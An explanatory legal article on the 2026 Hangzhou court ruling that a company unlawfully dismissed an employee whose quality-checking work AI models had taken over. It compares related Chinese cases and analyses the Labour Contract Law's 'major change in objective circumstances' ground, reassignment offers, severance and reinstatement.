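# The Hangzhou ruling on a worker replaced by AI and China's October 2026 guidelines on AI and employment

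## The Hangzhou case and the bodies that decided it

On 28 April 2026 the Intermediate People's Court in Hangzhou, a technology hub in eastern China, published a decision that a local company had unlawfully dismissed an employee whose work AI had taken over. On 23 October the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published national guidelines on AI and employment, and press coverage of them mentioned the court's decision. The ruling settled one man's dispute with his employer, while the guidelines address employers and officials across the country and contain no rule on dismissal.

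### How a dismissal reaches an intermediate court

A Chinese worker who thinks a dismissal was unlawful cannot go straight to court. Chen and Qin explain in *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them*, an article for the business news group Caixin, that under the Labour Dispute Mediation and Arbitration Law the two sides first take their dispute to a mediation and arbitration commission, and either side can sue if it is unhappy with the result. This first stage is compulsory, but the courts are free to disagree with its outcome, unlike the private arbitration that companies write into commercial contracts, where the award is usually binding. The lawsuit begins in a district court. The losing side can appeal to the city's intermediate court, whose judgment is ordinarily final.

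A dispute in the southern city of Guangzhou shows how the outcome can change as a case moves from arbitration to the courts. 许 (2026), in *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿*, a report from the newspaper China Youth Daily, describes the case of a graphic designer surnamed Wei, whose employer abolished his post after bringing in AI drawing software. The arbitrators found nothing unlawful in the dismissal and rejected his claim. Wei sued in the Nansha District Court and won, and the company lost its appeal to the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court. In the Hangzhou case, the worker won at arbitration, so the company that had dismissed him brought the lawsuit.

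English-language coverage sometimes confuses arbitration panels with courts. A Bloomberg story, *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026), attributes a similar decision in December 2025 to "another Chinese court". Chen and Qin make clear that the decision came from arbitrators in Beijing and that the city's labour bureau publicised it on 26 December. The Hangzhou dispute went through all three stages, so an arbitration panel and two courts had examined the dismissal by the time the case became news.

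### Zhou's job and how he lost it

The court gave the worker's surname, Zhou, but withheld the company's name. The fullest account of the facts in English is *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua on the Hangzhou government's website. It draws on the file the court released. Zhou, his lawyer and one of the judges later filled in some of the gaps in interviews with reporters.

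Zhou joined the company in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor, on 25,000 yuan a month (about 3,640 US dollars). He worked on the output of large language models, which generate text, matching users' queries with the models and filtering out content that was illegal or violated someone's privacy. 张, 沈 and colleagues (2026) report in *从“人机之争”到“人机协作”*, an investigation for the provincial newspaper Zhejiang Daily, that he had been working for a financial company in Hangzhou and moved in November 2022 to its newly created technology subsidiary. This would explain why some reports call the employer a tech firm and others a fintech firm. The models still needed people to correct them then, and Zhou's work was valuable partly because the corrections improved the models.

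About two years later, the models had taken over the checking. The company proposed to move Zhou from his supervisor's post to an ordinary operations job at 15,000 yuan a month, a cut of 40 per cent. He refused. He was 35, with a mortgage, a son who had just started kindergarten and parents to support. Talks failed, and in January 2025 the company notified him that it was ending his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation.

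Accounts differ on what reason the company gave Zhou, and when. According to the Hangzhou government's report, the company cited organisational restructuring and a reduced need for staff. *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (Pak, 2026), a story for the US broadcaster NPR, adds the disruptive impact of AI on the role. A digest of Zhou's interview with China Youth Daily, reposted in *以AI替代为由优化员工合法吗* (每日新闻摘录, 2026), also lists the "impact of AI technology" among the grounds for the dismissal itself. But according to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*, Zhou learned only during the arbitration that the company had wanted to demote him because AI could supposedly do his quality checks.

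These versions can all be true. The dismissal notice may well have mentioned AI in general terms, with the specific claim about Zhou's own duties coming later, when the company had to defend itself. But if Sixth Tone has the order of events right, the company asked Zhou to take a 40% pay cut without telling him the reason it would later rely on. That would make its attempt to agree new terms with him look weaker than the offer and refusal alone suggest, although none of the published findings depends on this point.

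### Three rounds, and what the courts found

Zhou went to arbitration. According to the Hangzhou government, he contested the sum, and the panel ruled the dismissal unlawful and supported his claim for additional compensation. The company sued in August 2025 in the court for Hangzhou's Yuhang district. It lost there and again on appeal to the intermediate court.

The company argued that advances in AI meant a machine could do the job more cheaply, according to *观察｜AI时代，不敢裁员也不愿招聘* (斯凯有话说, 2026), a commentary on hiring in Chinese firms. 周 (2026), in *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗*, reported for the newspaper Workers' Daily that the company called this a "major change in objective circumstances". That phrase comes from Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law, the national statute on ending employment, and covers an outside change that makes a contract impossible to perform. The company could also point out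 that it had offered Zhou another job before dismissing him, and money when it did.

Reporters recorded less of Zhou's argument. He said that the dismissal was wrongful, that the company owed him more than it had offered, and that he was right to turn down the lower post. In his May 2026 interview with China Youth Daily, he said he still could not understand why the company had ended his contract.

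The intermediate court made three findings, all against the company. The grounds the company had cited were not a major change under the statute, which typically means a change such as a relocation or a merger. The company had also failed to show that Zhou's contract had become impossible to perform. Its offer of another job with a large pay cut was not a reasonable reassignment.

An employer relying on Article 40(3) has to satisfy every one of these points, so failing on any one would have been enough for the company in Hangzhou to lose. Chen Shiyuan, the appeal judge in the Guangzhou case, told China Youth Daily that even after a genuine major change, the employer must negotiate new terms before it dismisses anyone. The Hangzhou case therefore can't be reduced to one proposition about AI. A company that made a better offer would still have faced the first two findings, and a company that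 had really been forced to relocate would still have faced the third if its offer was as poor as this one.

The district court had reasoned similarly. According to Chen and Qin, the Yuhang judges held that replacing someone essentially because AI does the job more cheaply is not a permitted ground for dismissal, and that the replacement did not make the contract impossible to fulfil. They also held that a new role at such a reduced salary was not a reasonable basis for negotiation. The intermediate court upheld the ruling. In its article of 28 April, which Swezey quotes, it wrote that the company's grounds "did not fall under negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties".

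Shi Guoqiang, a judge in the intermediate court's fifth civil division who handled the appeal, has since explained the decision to several news outlets. Most of his comments match the court's findings. He told Sixth Tone that the dismissal was essentially due to AI's cost advantage, and Zhejiang Daily that using AI to cut costs is a management decision whose gains capital and employees should share. An exception is his remark that he did not believe AI had yet reached the point of substantially replacing human workers, which *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (Jungco, 2026) quotes from the South China Morning Post.

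The reported findings suggest that the ruling did not rest on that belief. The Hangzhou government's account, which follows the court's own file, describes the models taking over Zhou's job and mentions no finding that they had failed to do so. The company lost because replacing Zhou with the models, even successfully, did not give it a lawful ground. Shi's remark therefore looks more like a comment on the state of the technology than part of the ruling's reasoning. 斯凯有话说 reads the ruling differently, taking the shared logic of the Chinese cases to be that AI has not truly replaced the job and that employers are using it as a shield. If the ruling did rest on that logic, it would weaken as models improved.

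The court also suggested that companies restructuring around AI first train staff for more skilled work that still needs a person. If they must move people, it suggested they make reasonable offers and cover extra commuting or housing costs. CGTN (2026), the state's English-language broadcaster, treats this advice as part of the ruling. Chen and Qin place it in the court's explanation of the case's significance, which seems the better description because the judges could decide whether the company had dismissed Zhou lawfully without addressing commuting costs.

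### April or May

The court released the case on Tuesday 28 April 2026 in a batch of "typical cases" about AI companies and the rights of their workers, timed for International Workers' Day on 1 May. Typical cases are decided cases that a Chinese court or agency publishes as examples, and they do not bind other courts. The court also published a white paper on labour disputes at around the same time. Sixth Tone reported, citing the white paper, that Hangzhou had handled 12,359 labour dispute cases in 2025, up 61.68 per cent on the year before, and that a growing number involved AI and big data.

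The court published the case on 28 April 2026 and probably decided it earlier that month, but several accounts treat the publication date as the date of the judgment. Digital Policy Alert's *Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court issued judgment determining that companies cannot terminate employees*, an entry in a database that tracks regulation, dates the judgment to 28 April. The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026), a New York Times article that the Malaysian newspaper carried on 20 May, places it "late last month". Only the Zhejiang Daily investigation dates the appeal decision separately, placing it in April without giving a day. The court may have decided and published the case on the same day, but the accounts don't show that it did.

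The month of May comes from English-language news coverage, much of which appeared a few days after the court published the case. NPR and CGTN ran the story on 2 May, Bloomberg ran it on 3 May, and China Daily published Wang (2026), *Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal*, on 5 May. All four reports describe the same Hangzhou man, surnamed Zhou, and a 40 per cent pay cut, and none describes a second Hangzhou decision. A later reference to a "May 2026" ruling on a Hangzhou worker replaced by AI is therefore to this case, dated by its news coverage, if the details match.

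Zhou is easily confused with the workers in two other disputes that reporters often mention alongside his. The Beijing worker, surnamed Liu, collected map data by hand for a company he had joined in 2009. The Guangzhou worker is Wei, the graphic designer. China Youth Daily gave Zhou the pseudonym Zhou Wei, but Zhou is still the surname in that name, and he is not the designer.

### The sums

The courts ordered the company to pay Zhou more than 260,000 yuan, or roughly 38,000 dollars. *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (新闻日日睇, 2026), an item from a Guangzhou television programme, gives the exact figure as 261,695 yuan. According to 斯凯有话说, Zhou had still not found work by October 2026, after looking for more than a year.

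The award is exactly 50,000 yuan less than the 311,695 yuan the company reportedly offered him at the start. This is strange, because he went to arbitration to get more money and then won three times. None of the reports that give these figures explains how they relate.

The more plausible reading is that the award came on top of money Zhou had already received, but this is a guess, because no report confirms that he took the 311,695 yuan he was offered. If the award instead replaced the offer, Zhou spent more than a year in litigation and ended up 50,000 yuan worse off, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's support for his claim for additional compensation. *Tech worker replaced by AI wins court battle*, from the Australian Computer Society (ACS), uses the phrase "extra compensation", though it relied on Chinese state media and may only be repeating their wording. The Guangzhou case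 shows that Chinese courts do order payments on top of what a worker has already received. Wei's employer had paid him a little over 41,000 yuan when it dismissed him, and the court ordered it to pay about 35,000 more, the difference between that severance and the double rate for an unlawful dismissal. That award was also smaller than the original payment, but Wei was still better off for having sued.

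The award and the company's offer were both unusually large for someone who had been at the company for a little over two years. Statutory severance in China is roughly one month's wage for each year of service, and an unlawful dismissal doubles it. Even doubled, Zhou's severance would be about five months' pay, or 125,000 yuan. The award was more than twice that, and the company's offer was higher still, at over twelve months' pay. Zhejiang Daily's account of his career suggests the likeliest explanation, which is that he came from the parent company and both sides were counting his years there as well.

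## Why replacement by AI was not a "major change in objective circumstances"

Zhou's employer relied on Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law, a narrow exception for companies facing a major change in objective circumstances. Chinese judges and arbitrators had long disagreed about how narrow the exception is, mostly in disputes over mergers, restructurings and falling orders, and that disagreement has carried over into the AI cases.

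### What the employer has to prove

The National People's Congress' *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007) took effect on 1 January 2008. Article 40(3), as translated by the lawyers Qi and Dong in *Is corporate merger 'significant change of objective circumstances'?*, lets an employer end a contract if the objective circumstances on which the two sides based it have changed significantly, the change makes the contract impossible to perform, and the employer and worker have tried but failed to agree on new terms. The employer must also give 30 days' written notice or pay an extra month's salary, and it owes severance.

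A dismissal that fails one of the earlier conditions is unlawful even if the employer pays the right sums. Wei, the Guangzhou graphic designer, received 41,000 yuan, made up of about 33,000 in severance and another 8,000 in place of notice (China National Radio, 2026, *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法*). His employer lost even though it had made both types of payment that Article 40(3) requires.

The employer must prove each condition. In Hangzhou, the company could not show that Zhou's contract had become impossible to perform. Wei's employer told the court it had verbally offered him a different design post, but it had no evidence of this and could prove only that they had discussed severance. The Beijing company that dismissed Liu, the map data collector, could not prove that it had consulted him about new terms. None of these workers had to show that AI did the job badly or that the company could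 afford to keep him.

Chen Shiyuan, the appeal judge in Wei's case, has given the fullest account of what "impossible" means when software takes over a job. She told China National Radio that a court should check whether the technology has substantially and permanently eliminated the post's function, and whether reasonable efforts such as training or a transfer could keep the contract going. Wei's employer had abolished his post while creating new ones for designers with broader duties, so it still needed designers. Article 40(3) does not mention training, but Chen's test makes it relevant. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, told Sixth Tone that courts will now examine whether a company has met its obligations to train and reassign staff. Under Chen's test, an employer that has tried neither will struggle to show that it had no other option.

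The Hangzhou court did not publish a test this detailed, but it is easy to see why the company failed on this point. It could have kept paying Zhou to check the models' output. That might have wasted money, but the company could still have performed the contract.

### How "objective circumstances" came to mean outside events

The phrase "objective circumstances" is vague, so courts rely on the Labour Ministry's 1994 explanation of the older Labour Law. *企业“组织架构调整”是否属于“客观情况发生重大变化”?*, by Zhang Bo and Wen Qiong of the law firm Guantao, quotes the explanation. The phrase covers force majeure and other circumstances that prevent the parties from performing all or part of the contract. The ministry's examples are an enterprise's relocation, its absorption by another in a merger, and the transfer of its assets. The ministry excluded circumstances that the Labour Law covers separately under economic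 layoffs.

This list looks odd today because it includes both events companies can't control, such as earthquakes, and decisions they make for profit, such as relocating, merging and selling assets. If a merger counts as a major change in objective circumstances, it is hard to see why a decision to buy software should not.

The High People's Court of Jilin, a province in north-east China, dealt with this problem in a case registered in 2017. A company had combined its north-eastern and north-western sales regions, which left one of the two regional managers, surnamed Qiu, without a post. The company offered to move him from Changchun to Shanghai at the same grade and pay, and dismissed him under Article 40(3) when he refused. The arbitrators rejected his claim. The trial court found the dismissal unlawful, the appeal court found it lawful, and the High Court restored the trial court's decision.

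According to the High Court, the ministry had written its list for a planned economy of state-owned enterprises. Relocation then usually followed a government decision. A merger typically meant that officials had arranged for a stronger enterprise to take over one close to bankruptcy, and a transfer of assets meant that a higher department had assigned state property to someone else. The enterprises mostly had to accept these decisions. The judges concluded that the ground covers only major events in a company's external environment that the company cannot change or control. Ordinary poor trading and reorganisation in pursuit of higher profits do not qualify.

 

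The Beijing authorities published a definition of a "major change in objective circumstances" on 24 April 2017, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. The Beijing High People's Court and the city's arbitration commission issued the current version on 30 April 2024, as Answer 79 in a set of questions and answers for the city's judges and arbitrators, *关于审理劳动争议案件解答（一）*. Answer 79 defines a major change as one that the employer and the worker could not foresee when they made the contract. The change must also prevent them from performing all the terms or the main ones, or make continued performance manifestly unfair, for instance through excessive cost, so that the purpose of the contract becomes hard to achieve.

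Three kinds of event generally qualify:

- natural disasters such as earthquakes, fires and floods
- changes in law or policy that cause an employer to relocate, transfer assets, stop production, switch production or restructure
- changes to the permitted business of an employer that operates under a concession

Relocation and asset transfers remain from the 1994 list, but they count only when a change in law or policy causes them. Mergers are no longer listed. L&E Global's *Termination Based on Position Elimination After Merger Deemed Illegitimate* (2026), a note from an alliance of employment law firms, describes a case in which a computer systems company dismissed an employee after a merger. The Beijing Third Intermediate People's Court held that a merger resulting from the employer's own business decisions is not a major change.

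The Hangzhou court, which the Beijing guidance does not bind, reportedly still gave relocations and mergers as typical examples. Those examples alone would be a weak reason for ruling out AI, since a merger can be just as voluntary as adopting AI. Chen and Qin report that the court gave a further reason in its comments on the significance of the case. In its view, adopting AI is a proactive strategy for staying competitive, and the resulting changes to a company's structure do not in themselves amount to a major change.

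### Liu, the map data collector

The clearest statement of this reasoning comes from the Beijing case. Liu joined a technology company on 1 July 2009 to collect map data by hand. In early 2024 the company decided to move entirely to automated collection led by AI, and abolished both his post and the navigation products department where he worked. L&E Global's *Replacing Employees with AI is an Operational Decision* (2026) dates his dismissal to 26 December 2024. In its written notice, the company followed Article 40(3) closely, saying that a major change had made the contract impossible to perform and that the two sides had failed to agree on amending it.

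Liu went to arbitration and claimed double compensation for unlawful dismissal. *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇* (Beijing Daily, 2025) sets out the arbitration commission's analysis. The commission found that the examples in Answer 79 are all irresistible and unforeseeable, and so fall outside an employer's routine business decisions and control of risk. The company had introduced AI on its own initiative to keep up with the market. This might well change which jobs it needed, but it was neither irresistible nor unforeseeable. The company had therefore shifted the normal risks of technological change onto Liu by dismissing him on this ground.

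The company sued and lost, then lost its appeal. The appeal judges accepted that it had adjusted its business because of technological development and market changes. In their view, however, every company faces such influences, and this one should have been able to foresee them in its normal operations.

The international law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports a further finding that the company had not produced enough evidence that it consulted Liu about changing his contract. The company would therefore have lost even if the arrival of AI had counted as a major change. Beijing's human resources bureau still focused on the point about AI when it published the dispute as one of the city's ten typical arbitration cases of 2025.

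Liu's case shows that point more clearly than Zhou's or Wei's. Zhou's employer had made him a poor offer, which gave the judges an easy reason to rule against the company, and Wei's employer was still looking for designers. Liu's whole department was gone, yet the arbitrators and both courts still held that no major change had occurred.

### The argument step by step

The reasoning in these cases comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

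1. A major change in objective circumstances is an event that the employer does not control and could not foresee.
2. A company that adopts AI does so by its own choice.
3. Technological change is a normal business risk, which a company should foresee.
4. The loss of a job to AI is therefore not a major change in objective circumstances.

The premise about foresight is the weakest. Answer 79 refers to what the parties could foresee when they made the contract, and Liu made his in 2009. *Beijing Labor Arbitration Case Declares AI-Driven Layoffs to Be Illegal* (Zhang, 2025) quotes a Shanghai lawyer, Qi Bin, as saying that neither employers nor employees could have foreseen how AI would alter the job market when they signed their contracts. The wording of Answer 79 gives his view some support. The appeal judges avoided his point by considering technological development in general. Any company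 can foresee that technology will change somehow, but it is much less clear that a map company in 2009 could have foreseen this change.

General foreseeability is also not enough to rule out a major change, because floods are foreseeable in the same sense and are on Beijing's list of major changes. Adopting an AI system differs from a flood because the company chooses to do it. The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise about choice, even though the word "uncontrollable" does not appear in Answer 79's definition. The arbitrators inferred that requirement from the examples, and the Jilin judges had reached much the same result from the history of the 1994 list.

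Zhou's case is easier on this point. His employer paid him to make its models more accurate, so it could foresee that they would one day need less correction.

Answer 79 also covers contracts that have become unfairly expensive to perform. Zhou's had not, because the company's cost was still the 25,000 yuan a month it had agreed to pay him. The only change was that a model could do his checks for much less. If a cheaper alternative were enough, an employer could use Article 40(3) whenever someone offered to do a job for less.

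At least one Chinese court has accepted that a company's own choice can be a major change. L&E Global's *Shanghai Court Upholds Legitimate Termination After AI-Driven Job Change* (2026) describes a data analyst surnamed Gui, who had worked for a retailer since 2004. In 2016 the retailer began installing an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which brings a company's records and processes together, in its stores across the country. Despite the note's title, the facts it describes don't involve AI in the current sense. The system removed much of the manual work with data, and the company abolished Gui's post in January 2017. The company repeatedly offered him a job in store management at the same rank and pay, with training. He refused, and it dismissed him that May.

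The Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court held that the dismissal was lawful because the system had objectively reduced the company's need for the work and the post had ceased to exist, which the court considered a major change. Yet the retailer had chosen its software as freely as Liu's employer chose AI, so the two rulings are hard to reconcile. The quality of the offer may have influenced the Shanghai judges, but the offer falls under a separate legal condition and does not make a business decision an outside event. Tracy Liu and Yannis Hu note in *Termination of employment contract under changes of circumstances* that different regions, and even different bodies within one region, interpret Article 40(3) differently.

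Chen, the Guangzhou judge, takes a position between the two. She told China National Radio that whether replacement by AI is a major change depends on whether, in the particular industry and job, the technology has become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. Her judgment, quoted in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), bars employers from passing on the risks of "normal technological updates". The Beijing arbitrators also wrote of normal risks. On this view, an employer could in principle win by showing that the change it faced was not normal.

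### Three hypothetical cases

None of the following cases has come before a court, so the likely outcomes are inferences from the rulings above.

Suppose first that Zhou's company had checked answers for a single large client, and the client refused to renew its contract unless software did all the checking. The demand comes from outside the company, which can fairly say it would have kept the human checkers if it could. But customers often change their minds, and the judges in Liu's case treated market changes as a risk that companies should foresee. The company could also look for other clients or give Zhou other work. It would probably lose in Beijing. It would have a better chance in Shanghai if it made him a good offer, or before a judge who shared Chen's approach if every client in the industry had begun to insist on the same thing.

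An employer would have a much stronger case if the law required it to automate. If a regulator, to protect privacy, forbade human staff to read users' queries and required companies to filter them automatically, Zhou's employer could no longer lawfully give him that part of his job. Beijing's list already includes changes in law that force a company to stop or switch production, and the change would not have been the company's choice. The company would still have to show that the ban covered the main part of his work, and to consult him about other posts.

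A company that adopts AI because the government encourages it is still making a decision, and it can decide how fast to move and what to do with its staff. Pak describes China's central leadership as pushing industries to adopt AI widely. If following that policy counted as a major change in objective circumstances, almost any employer in the country could claim one.

The hardest case involves a company that has not adopted AI. Suppose an agency sells subtitles written by human translators, its rivals start producing them with AI at a tenth of the price, and it closes the service because its customers have left. The argument that the employer chose AI doesn't apply here. But the agency still chose to close the service, and on the reasoning in the Jilin and Beijing cases, that is probably enough for it to lose.

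Courts have not always read "major change" narrowly. Zhang Bo and Wen Qiong describe a 2015 case in which a company had sold a line of business and was winding up the Shanghai branch that served it. It offered a quality manager the same job on the same pay at a related company, and dismissed him when he refused. The Shanghai Second Intermediate People's Court accepted that there had been a major change, reasoning that a company may adjust or abolish posts as its business requires. The Hangzhou court contrasted Zhou's dismissal with cases of downsizing and operating difficulties, which suggests it would be more sympathetic to the subtitling agency. But the 1994 explanation leaves economic layoffs to a separate provision, so an agency in serious trouble might have relied on the wrong article.

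### When competition leaves no choice

The subtitling agency points to the best objection to the whole argument, which is that calling the adoption of AI a choice assumes a company could have decided otherwise. If its competitors have all halved their costs, a company that keeps its human staff may not survive, so its decision to adopt AI is voluntary only in the sense that handing a wallet to a robber is.

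A court in Suzhou, a manufacturing city near Shanghai, considered a version of this objection in a case that did not involve AI. Guantao's case note *“客观情况”认定要点* describes the case. An electronics company's orders fell steeply in 2012. Its board resolved to restructure, and its union agreed in writing. The company tried to negotiate a departure, and then a change of post, with an employee surnamed Ding, who had worked there since 2001. When the talks failed, it dismissed him under Article 40(3). An audit report supported the company's forecast of heavy losses in the coming months unless it cut staff, and the arbitrators found in its favor.

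The court disagreed. It accepted that the downturn had left the company with little alternative, but held that reducing staff was still the company's own commercial decision. A major change in objective circumstances would be something like a government order to relocate, or a law that required the company to give up a line of business. Pressure from rivals who use AI will not meet this standard if a collapse in orders does not.

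The Guantao note argues, against the court, that "objective circumstances" in the statute means the facts on which the two sides relied when they made the contract, including the existence of the department or post. Abolishing the post therefore changes those circumstances, even if the company chose to do it. On this reading, the statute requires a major change in objective circumstances, but the court in effect required the change itself to be objective.

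This reading of the sentence is at least as natural as the court's, but it would let employers create their own grounds for dismissal by reorganising, since they control which posts exist. The Jilin judges gave this as a reason to read the provision narrowly, because companies could otherwise use restructuring to dismiss people at will and escape liability. The conditions about consultation would still offer some protection, but the requirement of a major change would add very little.

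The same reply works against most versions of the argument that competition forced the company to act. Nearly every business decision responds to pressure from customers, lenders or rivals. If pressure alone turned a decision into an outside event, Article 40(3) would cover almost any cost cut. Competition also rarely dictates the particular step the worker is complaining about. A company that has to adopt AI to survive may still be able to retrain the worker whose tasks the AI takes over, move him to another post, or agree terms for his departure.

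The reply is less convincing for a company that has tried all of this and has nothing left to offer. In that case, it is hard to distinguish an outside event from a business decision, and Chen's test, which considers the particular industry and job, seems to fit the facts better than a rule that a company's own decision never counts. Zhou's employer was far from that position, and no published account reports it claiming that it would have gone out of business if it had kept him.

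## Pay cuts, reassignment and the price of an unlawful dismissal

Before dismissing Zhou, the company asked him to take a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month, which he was free to refuse. Under Article 35 of the Labour Contract Law, an employer and a worker can change their contract if both agree and put the change in writing (China Justice Observer, *Labor Contract Law of China (2012)*, 2012). Article 17 makes the job description, place of work and pay compulsory terms of every contract, so a company needs the worker's consent to change any of them.

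This rule seems somewhat flexible in practice. In November 2026 the Intermediate People's Court in Yantai, a port city in Shandong province, published another case in which an employer had blamed a dismissal on software. Shuimu (2026), a local news site, reports the judge's advice to employers in *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工*. The judge accepted that a company may make reasonable transfers to meet its business needs. But it may not use a transfer to push someone into resigning, cut their pay sharply or make their work more intensive, and it must explain the move fully. The advice does not address how this fits with Article 35. A judge would probably accept a modest change of duties on the same pay, but require the worker's consent for anything that alters the main terms.

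### What makes an offer reasonable

An employer relying on Article 40(3) must try to agree on new terms with a worker before dismissing them, but the article sets no standard for the offer. If any offer would do, a company could propose a job that nobody would take and then treat the refusal as a failed negotiation. So the courts look at what the company offered.

The Hangzhou court found that the job offered to Zhou was not a reasonable reassignment because the pay cut was so large. A 40 per cent cut is too much, at least when combined with a drop in rank, but the court named no safe percentage, and its ruling does not show how it would treat a 15 per cent cut or a demotion on full pay. The retailer that won its case in Shanghai against Gui, the data analyst, had offered him the same rank and pay, with training. That is the only offer in these cases that an employer can safely copy, and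 it helped only because the Shanghai court had also accepted that there was a major change.

Lawyers and judges commenting since the ruling have emphasized pay and rank most. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, told Sixth Tone that courts will ask whether the negotiation was fair and free of substantial pay cuts or demotions. The work intensity that the Yantai judge raised matters too, because more work for the same salary is also a worse deal for the worker.

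The worker's skills also matter. Wei, the Guangzhou designer, could have used his in the new "full-scope designer" posts that his employer created when it abolished his job, and he told the court he would have accepted one, according to China Youth Daily. Distance seems more negotiable, since the Hangzhou court suggested that employers cover extra commuting or housing costs. CGTN reports that companies should first try to train staff for more skilled posts, and only then consider moving them to comparable ones. This is advice, so an employer that skipped the training and offered a comparable job straight away might still have made a reasonable offer.

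The employer also has to make a genuine offer. The worker in the Yantai case, surnamed Kang, had worked as a cashier since August 2015 and had an open-ended contract. In September 2024 the company proposed to abolish the post because it was automating its finance system. It said it had assessed Kang for its other vacancies and found Kang unsuitable for all of them. Kang objected that the company had tried neither a transfer nor any training before deciding this. The company dismissed Kang anyway under Article 40(3), on the ground that the two sides had failed to agree on new terms.

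The court found that the company had never tried to agree on any. Its own assessment form showed that it had ruled Kang out before the talks began, and during the talks it said it would not go ahead with a transfer. The judges held that it had, in substance, been negotiating Kang's departure. The company's trade union had objected in writing that the company was dismissing Kang without consulting first. The company also could not prove that the new software had made it necessary to abolish the post, and other people in the finance department were still at work.

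Wei's employer also discussed only severance. These two cases suggest that many employers will fail at an earlier stage than Zhou's employer, which at least offered him a specific job and salary.

### What the employer owes

Under Article 46, an employer owes severance when it dismisses someone under Article 40, lays people off under Article 41, or proposes ending the contract and the worker agrees. Article 47 sets the amount at one month's wage for each full year of service. A remaining period of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one adds half a month's wage.

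Suppose a worker earns 25,000 yuan a month and has been with the company for two years and eight months. The eight months count as a year, so N is 3.

| How the contract ends | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful dismissal under Article 40(3), with 30 days' notice | N: 3 × 25,000 | 75,000 yuan |
| The same, with a month's pay in place of notice | N + 1: 4 × 25,000 | 100,000 yuan |
| Unlawful dismissal without reinstatement | 2N: 6 × 25,000 | 150,000 yuan |

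The last figure comes from Article 87, which sets compensation for an unlawful dismissal at twice the severance standard.

An employer that has already paid severance owes only the difference, but courts may not all calculate it in the same way. Wei had received about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in place of notice. He sued for a little over 36,000 more and won a little over 35,000, according to *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌* (赵, 2026) in the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily. The award roughly equals the severance he had already received, so the court does not seem to have deducted the notice pay. The Yantai court ordered Kang's employer to pay another 78,000 yuan after deducting the severance "and other payments", which may have included notice pay. If the hypothetical worker had already received 100,000 yuan, the further award would be 75,000 on the Guangzhou approach, or 50,000 if the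 court deducted both severance and notice pay.

The sums reported in Zhou's case do not follow from this example, although his salary was the same. Ubergizmo (2026), a technology site, notes that Chinese coverage describes his award as 2N, or double severance. But Sixth Tone reports that the court ordered compensation for the unlawful dismissal "and related losses", so the total may include something else.

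Article 47 caps compensation for workers whose monthly salary is more than three times the local average for the previous year. It counts only three times that average as their monthly salary, and no more than 12 years of service. In the example, the cap would apply only if the average monthly wage in the worker's city were below about 8,333 yuan.

The cap can leave a higher-paid worker with less severance than a lower-paid colleague. Suppose the local average monthly wage is 10,000 yuan, and someone earning 60,000 a month loses their job after 15 years. The cap reduces their severance from 900,000 yuan to 360,000, which is 12 years at 30,000. A colleague with the same service who earns exactly 30,000 is not over the threshold, so all 15 years count and the severance is 450,000. Article 87 doubles whichever figure applies, so unlawfully dismissing the higher-paid worker also costs the employer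 less.

The formula also affects whether a worker should accept a pay cut, because Article 47 uses the average salary over the 12 months before the contract ends. If the hypothetical worker agreed to drop to 15,000 yuan and the company dismissed them a year later, N would have risen to 4, but severance would be 60,000 yuan instead of the 100,000 due on the old salary. The worker would also have given up 120,000 yuan in wages over the year.

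An employer that cuts pay without agreement risks owing severance even if the worker resigns. Article 38 lets a worker resign if the employer does not pay in full, and Article 46 gives severance to someone who leaves for that reason. A worker who resigns in the ordinary way gets none, so someone who quits over a proposed demotion may lose money they could have claimed by staying.

An employer that pays no severance can end up owing more. According to the National People's Congress text, Article 85 of the law allows the labour authorities to order the employer to pay by a deadline. If it misses the deadline, they order it to pay an additional 50 to 100 per cent of the sum owed.

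### Getting the job back

Article 48 gives a worker who was unlawfully dismissed the right to demand that the contract continue, and the employer must then take them back. If the worker does not want the job, or the contract can no longer continue, the employer must instead pay double compensation under Article 87.

Zhou asked for more money, as Pak reports, so the Hangzhou courts did not have to decide whether the company should restore a post it had handed to AI. Another worker might well ask for reinstatement, and the answer could depend on the city. *浅析是否能继续履行劳动合同的认定标准问题*, a note from the law firm Guantao, quotes 2007 guidance from Shanghai's High People's Court that allows judges to award money directly when the contract cannot continue, for example because the original post no longer exists. *Recent judicial guidance signals continued high risk of reinstatement in Beijing* (2024), from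 the international law firm DLA Piper, describes arbitrators and courts in Shanghai and Guangzhou as increasingly reluctant to order reinstatement, while employers in Beijing still face a high risk of it.

The Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, tried to make practice more uniform on 1 August 2025. Lu (2025), in *From reinstatement to non-competes*, lists the six situations in which judges now cannot order reinstatement:

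- the contract has expired and the law does not require an extension
- the worker has started to draw a pension
- the employer is bankrupt
- the employer has dissolved, other than through a merger or division
- the worker has taken another job that materially interferes with returning, or refuses to give it up when the original employer asks
- other objective circumstances make reinstatement impossible

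A post that has gone to AI is not on the list, so an employer would have to rely on the last item. This would be awkward, because the company would be arguing that its adoption of AI had made it objectively impossible to take the worker back, just after failing to persuade the judges that the same decision was an objective change that made the contract impossible to perform. A judge could still accept the argument, because reinstatement depends on what is practicable by the time of the judgment, when the whole department may have gone. But the employer could no longer assume that abolishing a post limits its liability to money.

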